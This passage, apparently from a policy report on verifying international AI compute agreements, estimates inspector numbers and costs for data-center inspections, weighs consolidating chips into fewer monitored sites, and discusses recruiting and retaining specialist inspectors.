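Reserving visits for risky cases makes sense for an agency that polices thousands of buyers with few staff, but less sense for an agreement between rival states. Inspectors who waited for signs of trouble would have little chance of finding a violation that produces no signs outside the building. A state might also regard a visit as an accusation if inspectors came only to suspicious sites, but not if visits were routine.

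Adjusting the inspections to the size of the site would answer much of the objection about cost. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose routine visits only to top-tier facilities, with other inspections following an anomaly or a state's request. A less selective version could look like this:

| Size of site | Sites | Checks each year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50,000 accelerators | 100 | four visits by ten inspectors | 200 |
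| 5,000 to 50,000 | 400 | one visit by four inspectors, three video inspections | 104 |
| 750 to 5,000 | 1,500 | a visit to one site in ten, one video inspection at the others | 57 |

This plan needs 361 inspectors to cover all 2,000 sites, fewer than the 400 needed for uniform visits to 500. But a smuggler would prefer the small sites, where inspectors usually rely on video. Randomly choosing which tenth of them to visit each year, and allowing extra visits after a suspicious delay measurement, would limit that advantage but not remove it.

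Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An inspectorate could negotiate access rules, record formats and instrument checks with these five companies and use them at hundreds of sites. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international governance of the most advanced AI can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. But he would leave trial inspections of data centers until the fifth and last phase of building an international agency, after the agency had begun monitoring whether countries followed its safeguards.

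If the United States and China inspected each other's data centers, China would need far more inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If the 500 sites were spread in the same proportions, Chinese inspectors would have 360 American sites to visit and American inspectors would have 50 Chinese ones. At four visits a year to each site, China would need 288 inspectors and the United States 40. An international inspectorate could share the work, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think its findings would be harder to dismiss as political.

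### Moving chips into fewer sites

Scher and colleagues would reduce the number of sites by consolidating chips into monitored facilities. Their limit for chips held elsewhere is 16 H100-equivalents, so even the smallest sites in the table would have to close or accept monitoring. Scher and Thiergart see a political advantage in centralizing chips, because fewer governments would have to take part.

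Under the assumptions above, the 1,900 sites with fewer than 50,000 accelerators hold 8.25 million in total. These would fit into about 92 sites of 90,000 accelerators each. An inspectorate of about 384 people could then send ten inspectors to each of the 192 large sites four times a year, and would no longer depend on video.

Consolidating existing chips would cost far more than it would save on inspections. Epoch AI's figures imply that new buildings and power connections for 8.25 million accelerators would cost about $200 billion. Visiting the 1,900 smaller sites four times a year would cost about $1.1 billion annually, so eliminating those visits would take more than a century to recover the construction cost. Consolidation would have to be justified by security, or by a limit so low that every small cluster matters.

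Consolidating only new chips would be much cheaper, since their owners need somewhere to put them anyway. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will provide only about a sixth of the total in two years. A rule requiring new chips to be installed at inspected sites would therefore cover most of the world's capacity fairly quickly.

Consolidating computing into fewer, larger data centers makes the sites easier to count, but each site could finish a forbidden training run sooner. Some of the inspectors freed by the reduced travel would therefore have to be stationed at the sites full-time.

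### Hiring the inspectors

Money may be a bigger problem in recruiting inspectors than in the overall budget. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates hire from fields where fewer private employers compete for the same people.

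Most of the inspection work in a data center does not require such engineers. Electricians can trace power feeds, network technicians can check cables, and accountants can reconcile ledgers. AI engineers would be needed mainly to read code, judge job records and update the tests. If 40 of the 400 inspectors were AI engineers who cost $1 million each, the annual bill would rise by $30 million, or 10 percent. Paying all 400 that much would double the bill to $600 million, still less than 0.1 percent of the hardware's value.

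Governments might find such salaries harder to accept than the total cost, because an inspector would earn several times as much as a senior diplomat. Borrowing engineers from AI companies would be cheaper, but they might inspect a competitor or a future employer. An inspectorate could prohibit both for a few years, but it would then have to pay engineers enough to accept the restriction.

Keeping experienced staff is also difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already causes it to lose expertise. With the same limit, an inspectorate of 400 would have to replace at least 57 people a year. The same researchers expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures could change several times during an inspector's seven years. A new AI inspectorate would do better without a fixed limit, at least for the specialists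 who design its tests.
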